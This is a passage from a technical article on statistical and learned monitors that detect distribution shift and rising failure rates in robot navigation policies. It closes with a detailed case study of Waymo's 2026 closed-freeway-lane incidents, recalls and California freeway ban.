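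One solution is to use a single trip per day, chosen at a random hour, but then an alarm takes at least 13 days. Another is to compare each image only with earlier ones from the same month and time of day, such as January evenings. That requires at least a year of recordings, so the monitor would have nothing to compare with in a robot's first winter. WATCH's weights can correct for a change in how often night trips occur, but only if the stored data include some night trips.

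Engineers also need alarms that work at different speeds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, contrasts a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse with the slow growth of plants around a farm robot. A monitor that needs two weeks of trips may be fast enough for the plant growth but is too slow for the lighting failure.

### Watching the policy's internal features

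Even a perfectly calibrated input alarm can be wrong about whether a change harms navigation, as with the new lighting and the new goal object in the redecorated houses. One response is to monitor the features a policy computes from an image instead of the image itself, because those features should mostly reflect what matters for steering.

Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, build such a detector into navigation policies that learn from human driving. Instead of a single number for each feature, the vision network produces a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training rewards correct steering but also penalises the policy when these curves differ from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The penalty for each feature is

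½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The KL divergence measures how far a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is from the standard normal curve, and it is zero when the two match. With σ at 1, it is 0.125 when μ is 0.5 and 4.5 when μ is 3. Training keeps the total divergence small for familiar images, so a large total in use suggests an unfamiliar one. The alarm threshold comes from normal recordings, cut into short segments.

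The researchers then tested the detector on a Spot robot, with 20 trials for each kind of failure. After an alarm, the robot located the part of the image responsible, then turned away from it, backed up or asked for help. For comparison, they also ran a version that chose its recovery movements at random:

| Failure | Detected | Handled | Handled with random movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera goes black | 20 | 20 | 20 |
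| Dead end | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Blocked path with a way round | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Moving obstacle suddenly close | 18 | 17 | 11 |

These are sudden, obvious events, so the results provide little evidence about gradual changes such as fading lane markings. The researchers also used 180 short recordings to compare InFeR with separate detectors that learned only from images. The best version of InFeR did better than all of them, but it also combined information from several images over time, which may explain part of its lead. Some of the detectors were about as good as a simpler version of InFeR at detecting failures, but worse at locating the cause. One highlighted the floor's texture when the problem was a closed door.

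InFeR's statistical guarantee is also weaker than it appears. Wang and colleagues argue that their segments are exchangeable because no two share images, but neighbouring segments of the same trip usually have the same corridor, light and weather, so their order can still carry information. Whole trips would be a safer unit, though conditions still change from trip to trip with the time of day.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also uses the policy's own features. A fixed network with random weights turns these features into numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce the numbers for successful trips. If it reproduces them badly, the situation is probably unfamiliar. The method looks for several unfamiliar observations in a row, combined with high uncertainty about the next movement, because a policy can often recover from a single strange image.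 An older approach learns from failures directly. Paudel describes a 2016 system that learned to predict from an image whether the robot's perception was about to fail. Such a system can ignore harmless changes, but only if its training included similar failures.

### Changes that leave the inputs almost the same

Small or rare changes are hard to detect with any of these methods. Suppose that a new glass door affects one trip in fifty, and that a network always recognises an image of it as new. On the other 49 trips the network is right half the time, so it is right 51% of the time overall. With bets of equal size, the best possible growth is about 0.0002 per guess, and the stake takes about 15,000 trips to reach 20. If the gambler instead staked nearly everything when the network was certain and nothing otherwise, the stake would reach 20 after the robot had met the door five times, or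 in about 250 trips. Luo and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee quick detection of every change, since a change can be as small as one likes.

An alarm can miss a change if the robot keeps learning. In Han and colleagues' experiments, a forecasting model that updated on new data adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, and its errors soon looked normal again. Without updates, the model's errors stayed high. For a robot that retrains on site, this suggests running a frozen copy of the original policy in the background and connecting the alarm to that copy.

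Monitoring internal features doesn't help if the policy never learned to respond to what has changed, such as a new one-way sign. The inputs also give little warning when pedestrians stop stepping aside. In both cases, the first clear evidence is a bad outcome, such as an illegal turn or a collision.

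## Alarms that watch for rising failures

An outcome alarm counts events such as collisions, missed goals, interventions and near misses, and sounds when they become too frequent. Changes that do no harm don't set it off, however strange the images look. But it needs the true result of at least some trips, and it can't sound until enough of them have gone wrong.

### A lower bound on the failure rate

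The risk-tracking test of Podkopaev and Ramdas starts with a set of scored trips from before deployment. From these, engineers calculate an upper bound on the original failure rate, which the true rate has at most a 2.5% chance of exceeding. During use, the software recalculates a lower bound on the current failure rate after every scored trip. The alarm sounds when

lower bound on current rate > upper bound on original rate + tolerance.

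Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital's linen robot failed on 5% of 1,000 test trips, which puts the upper bound at about 7%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds when the lower bound passes 12%. Builders then alter a wing, and the robot starts failing on 18% of its trips. After 100 trips, the lower bound may be only 4%, because few trips leave a lot of uncertainty. After 600 trips, it may be 13%, which sets off the alarm.

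The lower bound is looser than an ordinary one so that engineers can check it as often as they like. The probability that it ever exceeds the true rate is at most 2.5%. If the shift is benign, the alarm can sound only when one of the two bounds is wrong, so the false-alarm rate is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. The guarantee still holds if conditions keep changing, as long as the trips are independent.

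When conditions keep changing, however, the test tracks the average failure rate since monitoring began, which responds slowly to a late change. If the linen robot makes 2,000 trips at its old failure rate before the builders arrive, the average doesn't pass 12% until the robot has made over 2,300 more trips.

One solution is to start a new test after every trip and sound the alarm when any test does. The guarantee then concerns the average time to a false alarm, which could be as short as 20 trips with a 5% limit for each test, so each test needs a much stricter limit. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another method of this sort to harmful shifts and finds that the expected delay is shorter when the loss rises more. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses betting tests to monitor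 a model's risk while limiting false alarms.

### Harmless changes and missing answers

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their alarm on image classifiers, not robots. They altered pictures of handwritten digits in three ways and set a tolerance of 10 points. Only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although a person would probably find it the mildest of the three changes. When they added fog to photographs, only the thickest of three levels was consistently harmful. They also tried a betting test based on the classifier's errors, which reacted much the same way to slow drift whether or not the drift was harmful.

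The main difficulty is getting the true answers. The test needs at least some of them, according to MAPIE, an open-source software library that includes it.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few true answers with many predicted ones. It estimates the failure rate as

predicted rate on unchecked trips + (true rate − predicted rate on checked trips).

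For example, a vision-language model might classify 12% of 300 recorded trips as failures. Staff check 40 other trips and find that 15% failed, whereas the model classified 10% of them as failures. The estimated failure rate is therefore 12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%. If staff choose their 40 trips at random, the estimate is right on average even if the model is poor. A poor model makes the estimate less precise, so the software gives that model's predictions less weight.

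The researchers tested this on photographs that became gradually noisier, with one true answer for every 15 unlabelled images. The classifier's average error passed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the original test, which used only the true answers, did so at about step 800. Using predicted answers cut the delay by about a fifth. A monitor with no true answers never raised an alarm. The researchers allowed a false-alarm rate of 25%, which is high for a hospital, and a lower rate would lengthen the delays.

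### How long rare failures take to detect

Random checks find very little when failures are rare. If a robot fails on 2 trips in 10,000, staff who check 100 random trips a week will find about one failure a year.

Even with perfect records, detecting a rise takes many trips. As an illustration, suppose that serious failures rise from 1 to 2 per 10,000 trips and the operator learns of each one immediately. The classic method is Abraham Wald's sequential likelihood-ratio test from 1945. It keeps a score, which starts at 1 and measures how much better the new rate explains the results than the old one. Each failure doubles the score, and each trip without a failure multiplies it by 0.9998/0.9999. An alarm at 20 keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 5%, as in the betting tests. After the rise, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

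0.0002 × ln 2 + 0.9998 × ln(0.9998/0.9999) ≈ 0.0000386

per trip. It has to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 78,000 trips.

This calculation is optimistic because, as Podkopaev and Ramdas point out, Wald's test requires the distributions to be known. If the rate had risen to only 1.4 per 10,000, the score would shrink on average, and the alarm might never sound. Their own test doesn't require the new rate, but it does require a good estimate of the original one. If a robot fails 8 times in 80,000 normal trips, the upper bound on its failure rate is still almost 2 per 10,000.

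The rise is easier to detect if engineers know where it occurs. Suppose all the extra failures happen on the 1% of trips that pass roadworks. The failure rate on those trips then rises from 1 to 101 per 10,000, and a single failure multiplies the score by 101. A test that uses only roadworks trips needs about 82 of these trips to detect the rise, which corresponds to about 8,200 trips in all.

But an engineer may not know in advance that roadworks are the problem. Testing 100 subgroups, such as trips in rain, through tunnels or past schools, gives 100 chances of a false alarm. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5% means raising the threshold for each subgroup from 20 to 2,000. The roadworks test then takes about 21,000 trips.

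All three figures are slightly too low, because Wald's approximation ignores how far the last failure carries the score past the threshold. The table includes a correction for this, and the waiting times use the corrected figures:

| Trips tested | Wald's approximation | Corrected | One robot, 50 trips a day | Fleet, 50,000 trips a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trips | 78,000 | 84,000 | 4.6 years | 40 hours |
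| Roadworks only | 8,200 | 12,000 | 8 months | 6 hours |
| Roadworks as one of 100 subgroups | 21,000 | 25,000 | 16 months | 12 hours |

For a single robot, the test of all trips is nearly useless, since the building will probably change several times in the 4.6 years before the alarm sounds. For the fleet, the alarm sounds within two days, but after the same number of failures, about 17 on average.

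Engineers also have to choose the subgroups before looking at the results. If they single out roadworks because three failures happened there, they can't use those same failures as evidence and keep the threshold at 20. They need to test the suspicion on new trips, or raise the threshold to account for every other pattern they might have noticed.

Counting near misses gives a faster answer because they are more common than failures. If they rise from 1 to 2 per 100 trips, the same kind of test needs only about 800 trips, or 16 days for the single robot. Counting them helps only if near misses and failures rise together. A robot with an outdated map, for example, can deliver linen to the wrong room without coming near anyone.

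Interventions are also more common than serious failures, but they can increase simply because a more cautious supervisor has started work. Counting only completed trips can hide failures. Using the InFeR detector, Wang and colleagues' robot completed a 300-metre route through an indoor plaza and a park despite several critical failures, because it recovered from them by itself. The operator should therefore count recoveries as well as completed trips.

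### Finding the groups of failures

Sorting interventions by place and hour takes little more than a spreadsheet. It works for a single bad junction, but not for a cause such as glass doors, which may be scattered all over a city. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) groups failures by what happened in the scene.

Their software takes the video around each failure and keeps only the frames that differ noticeably. A vision-language model describes the scene and suggests a cause. A language model then sorts the suggested causes into named groups several times, using differently worded instructions, merges the results into one list, and assigns each failure to a group. Failures that fit no group stay separate. After a shift, these may be the most interesting ones, because they may be of a new type.

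The researchers could check the suggested causes only for manipulators, robot arms that handle objects. They used 100 simulated and 30 real recordings of failed kitchen tasks for which experts had written the causes. Another language model judged that the explanations matched the experts' in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of real ones when the frames were chosen to be distinct, compared with 66% and 42% when they were taken at one per second. Because more than two in five explanations of real failures did not match the experts', engineers should treat the groups as suggestions to investigate.

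Gupta and colleagues also applied the method to dashcam videos of car crashes and to a robot navigating a simulated office by camera. The robot's collisions included some with thin protruding objects, some with featureless surfaces and some in narrow gaps. Experts had not labelled these failures on a large scale, so the researchers judged whether the groups made sense and were useful for practical tasks such as monitoring a running system. Groups like these could serve as subgroups in the tests above, provided that the tests use later trips.

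### Detecting a failure during the trip

The alarms described so far compare many trips, so they can't stop a trip while it is going wrong. Agia's dissertation describes Sentinel, a pair of monitors that check a learned policy as it runs. The robots were again manipulators, some on wheels, with tasks such as closing a box or pushing a chair.

One monitor, STAC, checks whether the policy's plans are consistent. The policy plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. STAC samples many plans at each step, measures how much their distribution over the overlapping period has changed, and adds up the changes during the trip. A policy that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right builds up a high total. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the totals from successful trips, so engineers can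 set it without examples of failure.

STAC can miss a robot that steadily does the wrong thing, such as standing still. For these cases, the other monitor uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress, given a video of the trip so far, the task and the time limit. Each response took 14 seconds on average.

On a real robot that pushed a chair, 10 successful and 10 failed trips gave these results:

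| Monitor | Failures detected | Successes with no alarm | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9.8 seconds |
| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 12.9 seconds |
| Both together | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9.6 seconds |

In simulated tests where the robot mostly failed by making no progress, STAC alone detected 44% of failures and the pair detected 93%.

The box-closing test shows how Sentinel deals with harmless changes. Agia changed the sizes of the boxes, and the policy still succeeded on 41% of attempts. Three monitors that compared images with those from earlier successes raised a false alarm on every successful attempt. The best version of STAC raised false alarms on only 7% of them and detected 99% of the failures.

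Sentinel's false-alarm limit applies to each trip separately, and only to trips under the same conditions as the successful ones used to set the threshold. The chair test had only 10 of those successful trips. A new, similar trip has a one in eleven chance of having the highest total of the eleven, so ten trips can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 9%.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate per trip is too high when failures are rare. In 10,000 trips with 2 failures, the monitor would raise about 500 false alarms, and at most 1 alarm in 250 would be real. If the policy failed on a tenth of those trips, the same monitor would be useful, because it would raise up to 1,000 real alarms and about 450 false ones.

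### Predicting a failure before it happens

Agia notes that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and is not designed to predict them. Another approach is to train a second model on the policy's successes and failures. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes such a model for navigation inside blood vessels, a very different setting from a corridor or a street.

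The researchers trained the navigation policy, then recorded its successful and failed attempts in simulation. They used these recordings to train a small recurrent network, which keeps a summary of its past inputs, to estimate the probability of failure within the next 20 control steps. They used 70% of the attempts for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing, without splitting any attempt between sets. Otherwise, nearly identical moments from one attempt could have appeared in both the training and test data and made the predictor look better than it was.

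The predictor was trained on a single anatomy and altered versions of its shape, so a very different anatomy could mislead the policy and the predictor at the same time. The same could happen to a hospital robot whose failure predictor was trained only on the building before a renovation.

The method described earlier that combines unfamiliar observations with uncertainty about the next movement doesn't need recorded failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* tested it on manipulators and reports that requiring both signs before raising an alarm caught 91% of failures. Raising an alarm when either sign appears gives earlier warnings and misses fewer failures, but causes more false alarms. The researchers suggest this version for robots that could endanger people.

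### Records of where perception fails

A robot that follows the same routes can also record how well its perception works at each place. Paudel describes a 2018 system by Gurău and colleagues that does this for pedestrian detection. When the robot returns to a place, the system uses the record to decide whether the robot may drive itself or a person must take over. The system can also apply the record to a new place that looks similar.

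The decision depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. As an illustration, suppose that a missed pedestrian is as bad as 200 unnecessary handovers to a person. The robot should then drive itself only where the probability of a miss on the next pass is below 1/200. A simple estimate of this probability after n passes with k misses is

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

The robot must pass through a place about 200 times without a miss before it may drive itself there, or about 400 times if there has been one miss. Gurău and colleagues use a more elaborate calculation. A hospital robot could pass its main lift 200 times within weeks, but it might take years to make as many passes through a rarely used wing.

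Similar records exist for localisation. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) describes a "localization envelope", a forecast of how well a robot will locate itself along a taught route. The original version needed several teaching runs, but a later one used the route's appearance to make a forecast from a single run. *Learning Camera Performance Models for Active Multi-Camera Visual Teach and Repeat* (2021) describes a map that stores a separate performance model for each of the robot's cameras.

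These methods assume, as that paper acknowledges, that the route doesn't change drastically. A record of good performance can therefore become outdated. If someone replaces a brick wall with glass, the robot may still be allowed to drive itself past it based on the old record.

*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) relies less on the history of each place. Before the robot enters a new building, a model learns which views tend to cause perception errors, wherever they occur. In the building, the robot learns how often such errors lead to failed movements and takes this into account when planning routes. A failure at one glass door can therefore make it more careful at others. In simulation, this method worked better than a baseline that relied on failure frequencies.

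### Places that stop producing evidence

Acting on any of these methods can leave a robot with no new data about a place, just as always avoiding a busy corridor does. Suppose a robot misses one pedestrian in 50 passes of a loading bay, and the system then bans it from driving itself there. The estimated probability of a miss is 2/52, or about 4%. If nobody scores any further passes, the estimate stays at 4% even after engineers fix the detector, and the ban never ends.

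The same thing can happen to a whole fleet. If the company in the earlier example routes its vehicles around all roadworks, its failure rate falls back to about 1 per 10,000 trips and the alarm stays silent. The policy still handles roadworks as badly as before, but the company no longer collects data on how it performs there. If a road crew closes a lane without warning, a vehicle may have to deal with the closure anyway.

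Monitoring in medicine has a related problem. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* describes a hospital warning system that reduced deaths by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics. When a patient recovers because of a warning, the warning can look like a false alarm. Similarly, when a safety driver takes over after a predicted failure, nobody learns whether the vehicle would have failed. The operator will overestimate the failure rate by counting every takeover as a failure and underestimate it by counting none.

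Perception is the easiest part to keep testing. While a person drives through the loading bay, the detector can run in the background, and staff can later compare its output with the recording. The choice of movement is harder to test this way because the recording shows only what followed the driver's movements.

To test the whole policy, an operator has to let it drive through some difficult places under supervision. The operator should select these trips at random, because supervisors who choose them may prefer quiet days.

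Supervised trips are far more practical for a large operator than for one with a single robot. If a company runs 50,000 trips a day, about 500 would normally pass roadworks. By sending a random tenth of these through with a safety driver, it would collect 120 supervised trips, roughly what the roadworks test needs, in less than three days. A single robot that makes 50 trips a day passes roadworks about once every two days. Even if someone supervised each one, collecting 120 trips would take eight months, and the roadworks would probably be gone by then.

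## Robotaxis and closed freeway lanes in 2026

In 2026, Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator in the United States, twice took its driverless taxis off freeways because of roadworks. Its cars drove into closed freeway lanes 13 times in April and May, and 11 more times in October and November, after Waymo had changed the software to prevent it.

The spring events are unusually well documented because Waymo recalled the vehicles and sent a dated account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. In a software recall like this one, the company reports a defect and installs new software, and nobody has to return a car.

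### Thirteen entries in the spring

On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign and into a freeway construction zone. On 19 April, the same thing happened five more times. Waymo described these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which says road crews had planned the closures. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. The filing doesn't state where this restriction applied or how long it lasted, but Waymo cars were driving on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area four weeks later.

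On 18 May, seven cars there drove between the cones closing off a neighbouring lane and entered lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, who posted a video the next day, was probably in one of them. SFist (2026) quotes him describing how the car sped up among construction trucks while police chased it. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Slade recalled that the trouble began where several lanes were merging. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

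The Field Safety Committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving again. Waymo paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Its statement mentioned "recent technical learnings" but no incident. The Safety Board, a higher body, asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. Recall 26E035 covered all 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a human driver. It was the sixth recall of Waymo's fleet, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and came soon after one over flooded roads.

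### Two causes of the same mistake

Waymo said its driving system sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. For the Bay Area events, the filing joins these two causes with "and/or", so it is unclear how many of the seven cars had each fault.

The filing doesn't describe how the system chooses its movements, but a simplified planner shows how either fault could send a car through the cones. Suppose that the planner gives each possible movement a cost and picks the cheapest. The car is next to merging traffic, and staying in its lane carries a small risk of a collision, with a cost of 10. The cost of entering the coned-off lane is the probability that the lane is closed, as the system estimates it, multiplied by a penalty for driving in a closed lane. With invented numbers:

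| Situation | Estimated probability that the lane is closed | Penalty | Cost of entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure not recognised | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | Enters |
| Closure recognised, penalty too low | 0.9 | 8 | 7.2 | Enters |
| Closure recognised, penalty high enough | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | Stays in its lane |

Engineers can correct the first fault by improving perception, for example by training on more images of cones and closure signs. Better perception would hardly help with the second fault, which needs a different penalty. An engineer who tested only whether the system recognised closures in recorded images would miss the second fault. Slade's account of cars merging from several sides would fit the second fault, since the system may have been steering away from those cars.

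In the simpler Phoenix events, the ramp looked much as it always had, apart from a sign, but the correct action had changed, as on a street that has just become one-way. If the map still showed the ramp as open, the events also involved stale memory. Road crews had planned the closures, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before the cars set out.

### The June software and the return to freeways

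Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them more priority over other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one, and responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier and to let remote staff help more when a car enters a zone.

Several of these measures still work only if the car detects a possible construction zone. If it doesn't, it won't slow down for the zone or use the improved response to a police car inside it. Better information about planned closures doesn't depend on detection, but it can't help when a crew closes a lane without notice.

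NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated 17 June, describes the software remedy as still under development, but Waymo stated in an amended filing of 2 July that it had begun installing the software on 16 June. The letter probably relied on Waymo's original report, which it dates to 12 June. By 29 June, all vehicles capable of driverless operation had the new software.

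Sources also give two dates for the return to freeways. The amended filing states that Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported a gradual restart from 29 July. Both can be right if the cars first returned without paying passengers. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* spoke of "welcoming riders" back in July, and the company described a period of simulation and testing before that. Phoenix came first, and SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reported that the Bay Area and Los Angeles were due to follow within days.

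Waymo included roadworks in its operating scope when passengers returned. Gizmodo quotes a company statement that freeway operations would resume across the whole service area, "including areas with construction".

### Closed lanes again in the autumn

The problem recurred about two months later, on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic, for instance so that a crew can clear debris. A video that spread widely on social media shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

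Drivers can normally pass a slow vehicle on a freeway, but not during a traffic break. The June software might not have helped, because its improved response to emergency vehicles applied only when the system detected a possible construction zone. Auto.cz's *Autonomní taxíky Waymo nesmí na kalifornské dálnice. Stahují se ze všech* reports that the Highway Patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

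On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless vehicles, banned Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The ban, which doesn't cover ordinary streets, became public on 17 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV found these operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones containing workers and equipment. The DMV noted that this had happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of 18 May.

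The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway service in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 19 November, it filed recall 26E086 over closed freeway lanes. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, which is Waymo's entire driverless fleet according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). It is larger than the June recall partly because it includes the sixth-generation driving system as well as the fifth.

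Waymo had no software fix ready when it announced the recall, so it kept its robotaxis off freeways in the meantime. In late November, Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* still reported no date for their return.

### How the November dates fit together

The count of 11 events comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car site's summary of the recall filing and a weaker source than the June documents. The summary lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates the DMV's examples to 5 and 6 November.

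The two sets of dates are compatible. In June, Waymo counted each car that entered a zone as a separate event. If it did the same in November, the three cars near Burlingame account for three of the first eight incidents. The three incidents on 9 November, two days before the ban, would then involve a different group of cars. On that count, the DMV's public examples leave out seven of the 11 incidents, or eight if the traffic break on Interstate 280 does not count as a closed-lane incident.

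The filing may separate the last three from the rest because Waymo narrowed its operating scope on 6 November and three cars still entered closed lanes. If so, those three are the most worrying of the 11, because a restriction is supposed to work even when the software fails. The start date is also uncertain evidence, since the first day of a month may mark the beginning of a review rather than the first incident after the summer.

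### An officer out of sight

The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November, 26E087, concerns police who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped at a police-controlled intersection when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

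The officer's order still applied when the officer was out of view, but the car behaved as if it had ended. The household agents made a similar mistake when they deleted a correct memory after failing to see a chair. A car that never dropped such an order would make the opposite mistake and block the intersection long after the police had left. The software needs a rule for when an order ends, such as when the officer gives a new signal or when there is good evidence that nobody is directing traffic any more.

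Waymo described the same pattern in an earlier recall, documented in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars stopped for a school bus but drove on before the bus had switched off its red lights or folded back its stop arm. The repair for that recall may not have worked either. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 because most of the known violations came after Waymo had reported deploying the repair, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

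Waymo began installing the update for police signals in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. AutoSpies attributes part of the delay to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should respond to manual traffic control.

### From the first event to a repair

The table counts days from the first event in each group:

| Group | First event | Restriction | Recall report | Software update begins |
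|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps | 11 April | 20 April or later (at least 9 days) | 12 June (62 days) | 16 June (66 days) |
| Bay Area cones | 18 May | 19 May (1 day) | 12 June (25 days) | 16 June (29 days) |
| Autumn closures | 1 October or later | 11 November (up to 41 days) | 19 November (up to 49 days) | None when Waymo announced the recall |
| Police signals | 8 May | None reported | 19 November (195 days) | Mid-September (about 130 days) |

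In the spring, Waymo's committees made every decision. The Field Safety Committee could restrict driving within a day because Waymo owns all the cars and controls where they go. New software took four weeks after the Bay Area events. The formal recall had little effect on road safety because the cars were already off the freeways.

In the autumn, the DMV imposed the first clearly documented restriction. It acted six days after the closure near Burlingame, but up to 41 days after the first incident in the filing. If Waymo did narrow its operating scope on 6 November, its response took up to 36 days. Both upper limits are much longer than the single day in May, but seven cars in one day are easier to notice than eight incidents over five weeks.

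### What the monitoring caught and what it missed

Waymo's monitoring worked quickly when many cars failed at once. The committee met the day after the five events in Phoenix and the day after the seven in the Bay Area, but it did not begin its review after the single event of 11 April. A single car driving past a closure sign may have looked like an isolated error, but an immediate restriction could have prevented the five events that followed.

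The filing doesn't describe how Waymo learned of each event. A car that fails to recognise a closure may log the trip as ordinary, as the hospital robot may when it stops at the wrong room. Riders, police and road workers can see the mistake, and so can staff who compare the car's route with the road authority's list of closures. The Bay Area and Interstate 280 events both became public through video, though Waymo may already have known about them.

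An outcome alarm that counted collisions would have missed the six cars that drove into closed roads in Phoenix. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that, at the time of the recall, federal data listed only four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near the area's freeways, none of them in a construction zone. Entries into closed lanes can be counted even when there is no collision, but someone first has to decide that they are failures worth counting.

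The events also came in groups. The 13 spring events happened on three days, and at least six of the 11 autumn incidents probably happened on two. All the cars run similar software, so a closure that misleads one is likely to mislead the next. Seven entries in one day are therefore no more independent than trips by robots in the same snowstorm. If staff recognise the first entry within minutes, they can reroute the rest of the fleet. The filing gives no times of day, so it is impossible to tell how many of the seven cars an early warning could have stopped.

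Monitoring after a repair checks whether the repair worked. Waymo said in July that it would bring freeway service back gradually and monitor it closely. Its findings from August and September aren't public. A summer without known problems could mean that the new software worked at first and conditions then changed, or that few cars encountered a difficult closure while the service was still small.

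### Waymo's record and the DMV's objection

Waymo says the closed-lane events in the autumn caused no collisions or injuries. It called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* described the two November recalls as standard steps in refining the technology. The company also claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries overall than human drivers.

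Some outside evidence supports the general claim. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% lower than that of human drivers, though its researchers warned that reporting rules differ for the two. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but the company had also put more cars on the road.

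None of this addresses the DMV's objection about people working in closed lanes. Construction zones account for a tiny share of Waymo's driving, so its cars could be safer than human drivers on average and still be unacceptably dangerous to road workers. An average hid a serious danger in the hospital's altered wing in the same way.

The absence of collisions is only somewhat reassuring, because 11 entries into closed lanes are too few to rule out a very high risk. If each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, 11 in a row would still pass without one about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). Entries that happen in groups provide even less evidence.

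### Rare closures or new ones

The number of entries isn't enough to judge how well the software handles closures, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many closures its cars passed safely. At Waymo's reported rate of over half a million trips a week, 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November come to about one per 260,000 trips. Most trips never go near a closed freeway lane, so that figure is a poor measure of how the cars behave when they reach one.

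The June repair is also impossible to judge without knowing how many closures the cars passed. Suppose, for illustration, that they passed 2,000 in April and May. Thirteen entries would then be a rate of 0.65%. If they passed 20,000 in the autumn, the rate fell to 0.055%, and the new software was a great improvement, though still not good enough. If they passed 2,000, the rate fell only to 0.55%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Waymo added freeway service in Miami in May and in Austin in September, so the number of closures may well have grown, but the size of any increase is unknown.

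These closures may not have been a distribution shift, since they can hardly have been completely new to the system. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after more than a year of rides for employees and their guests, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how the company also prepared with large numbers of artificial scenarios and worked with the Highway Patrol on procedures for driverless cars. The rides and scenarios very likely included some roadworks. By October, after a recall devoted to construction zones, Waymo's engineers certainly knew about the problem.

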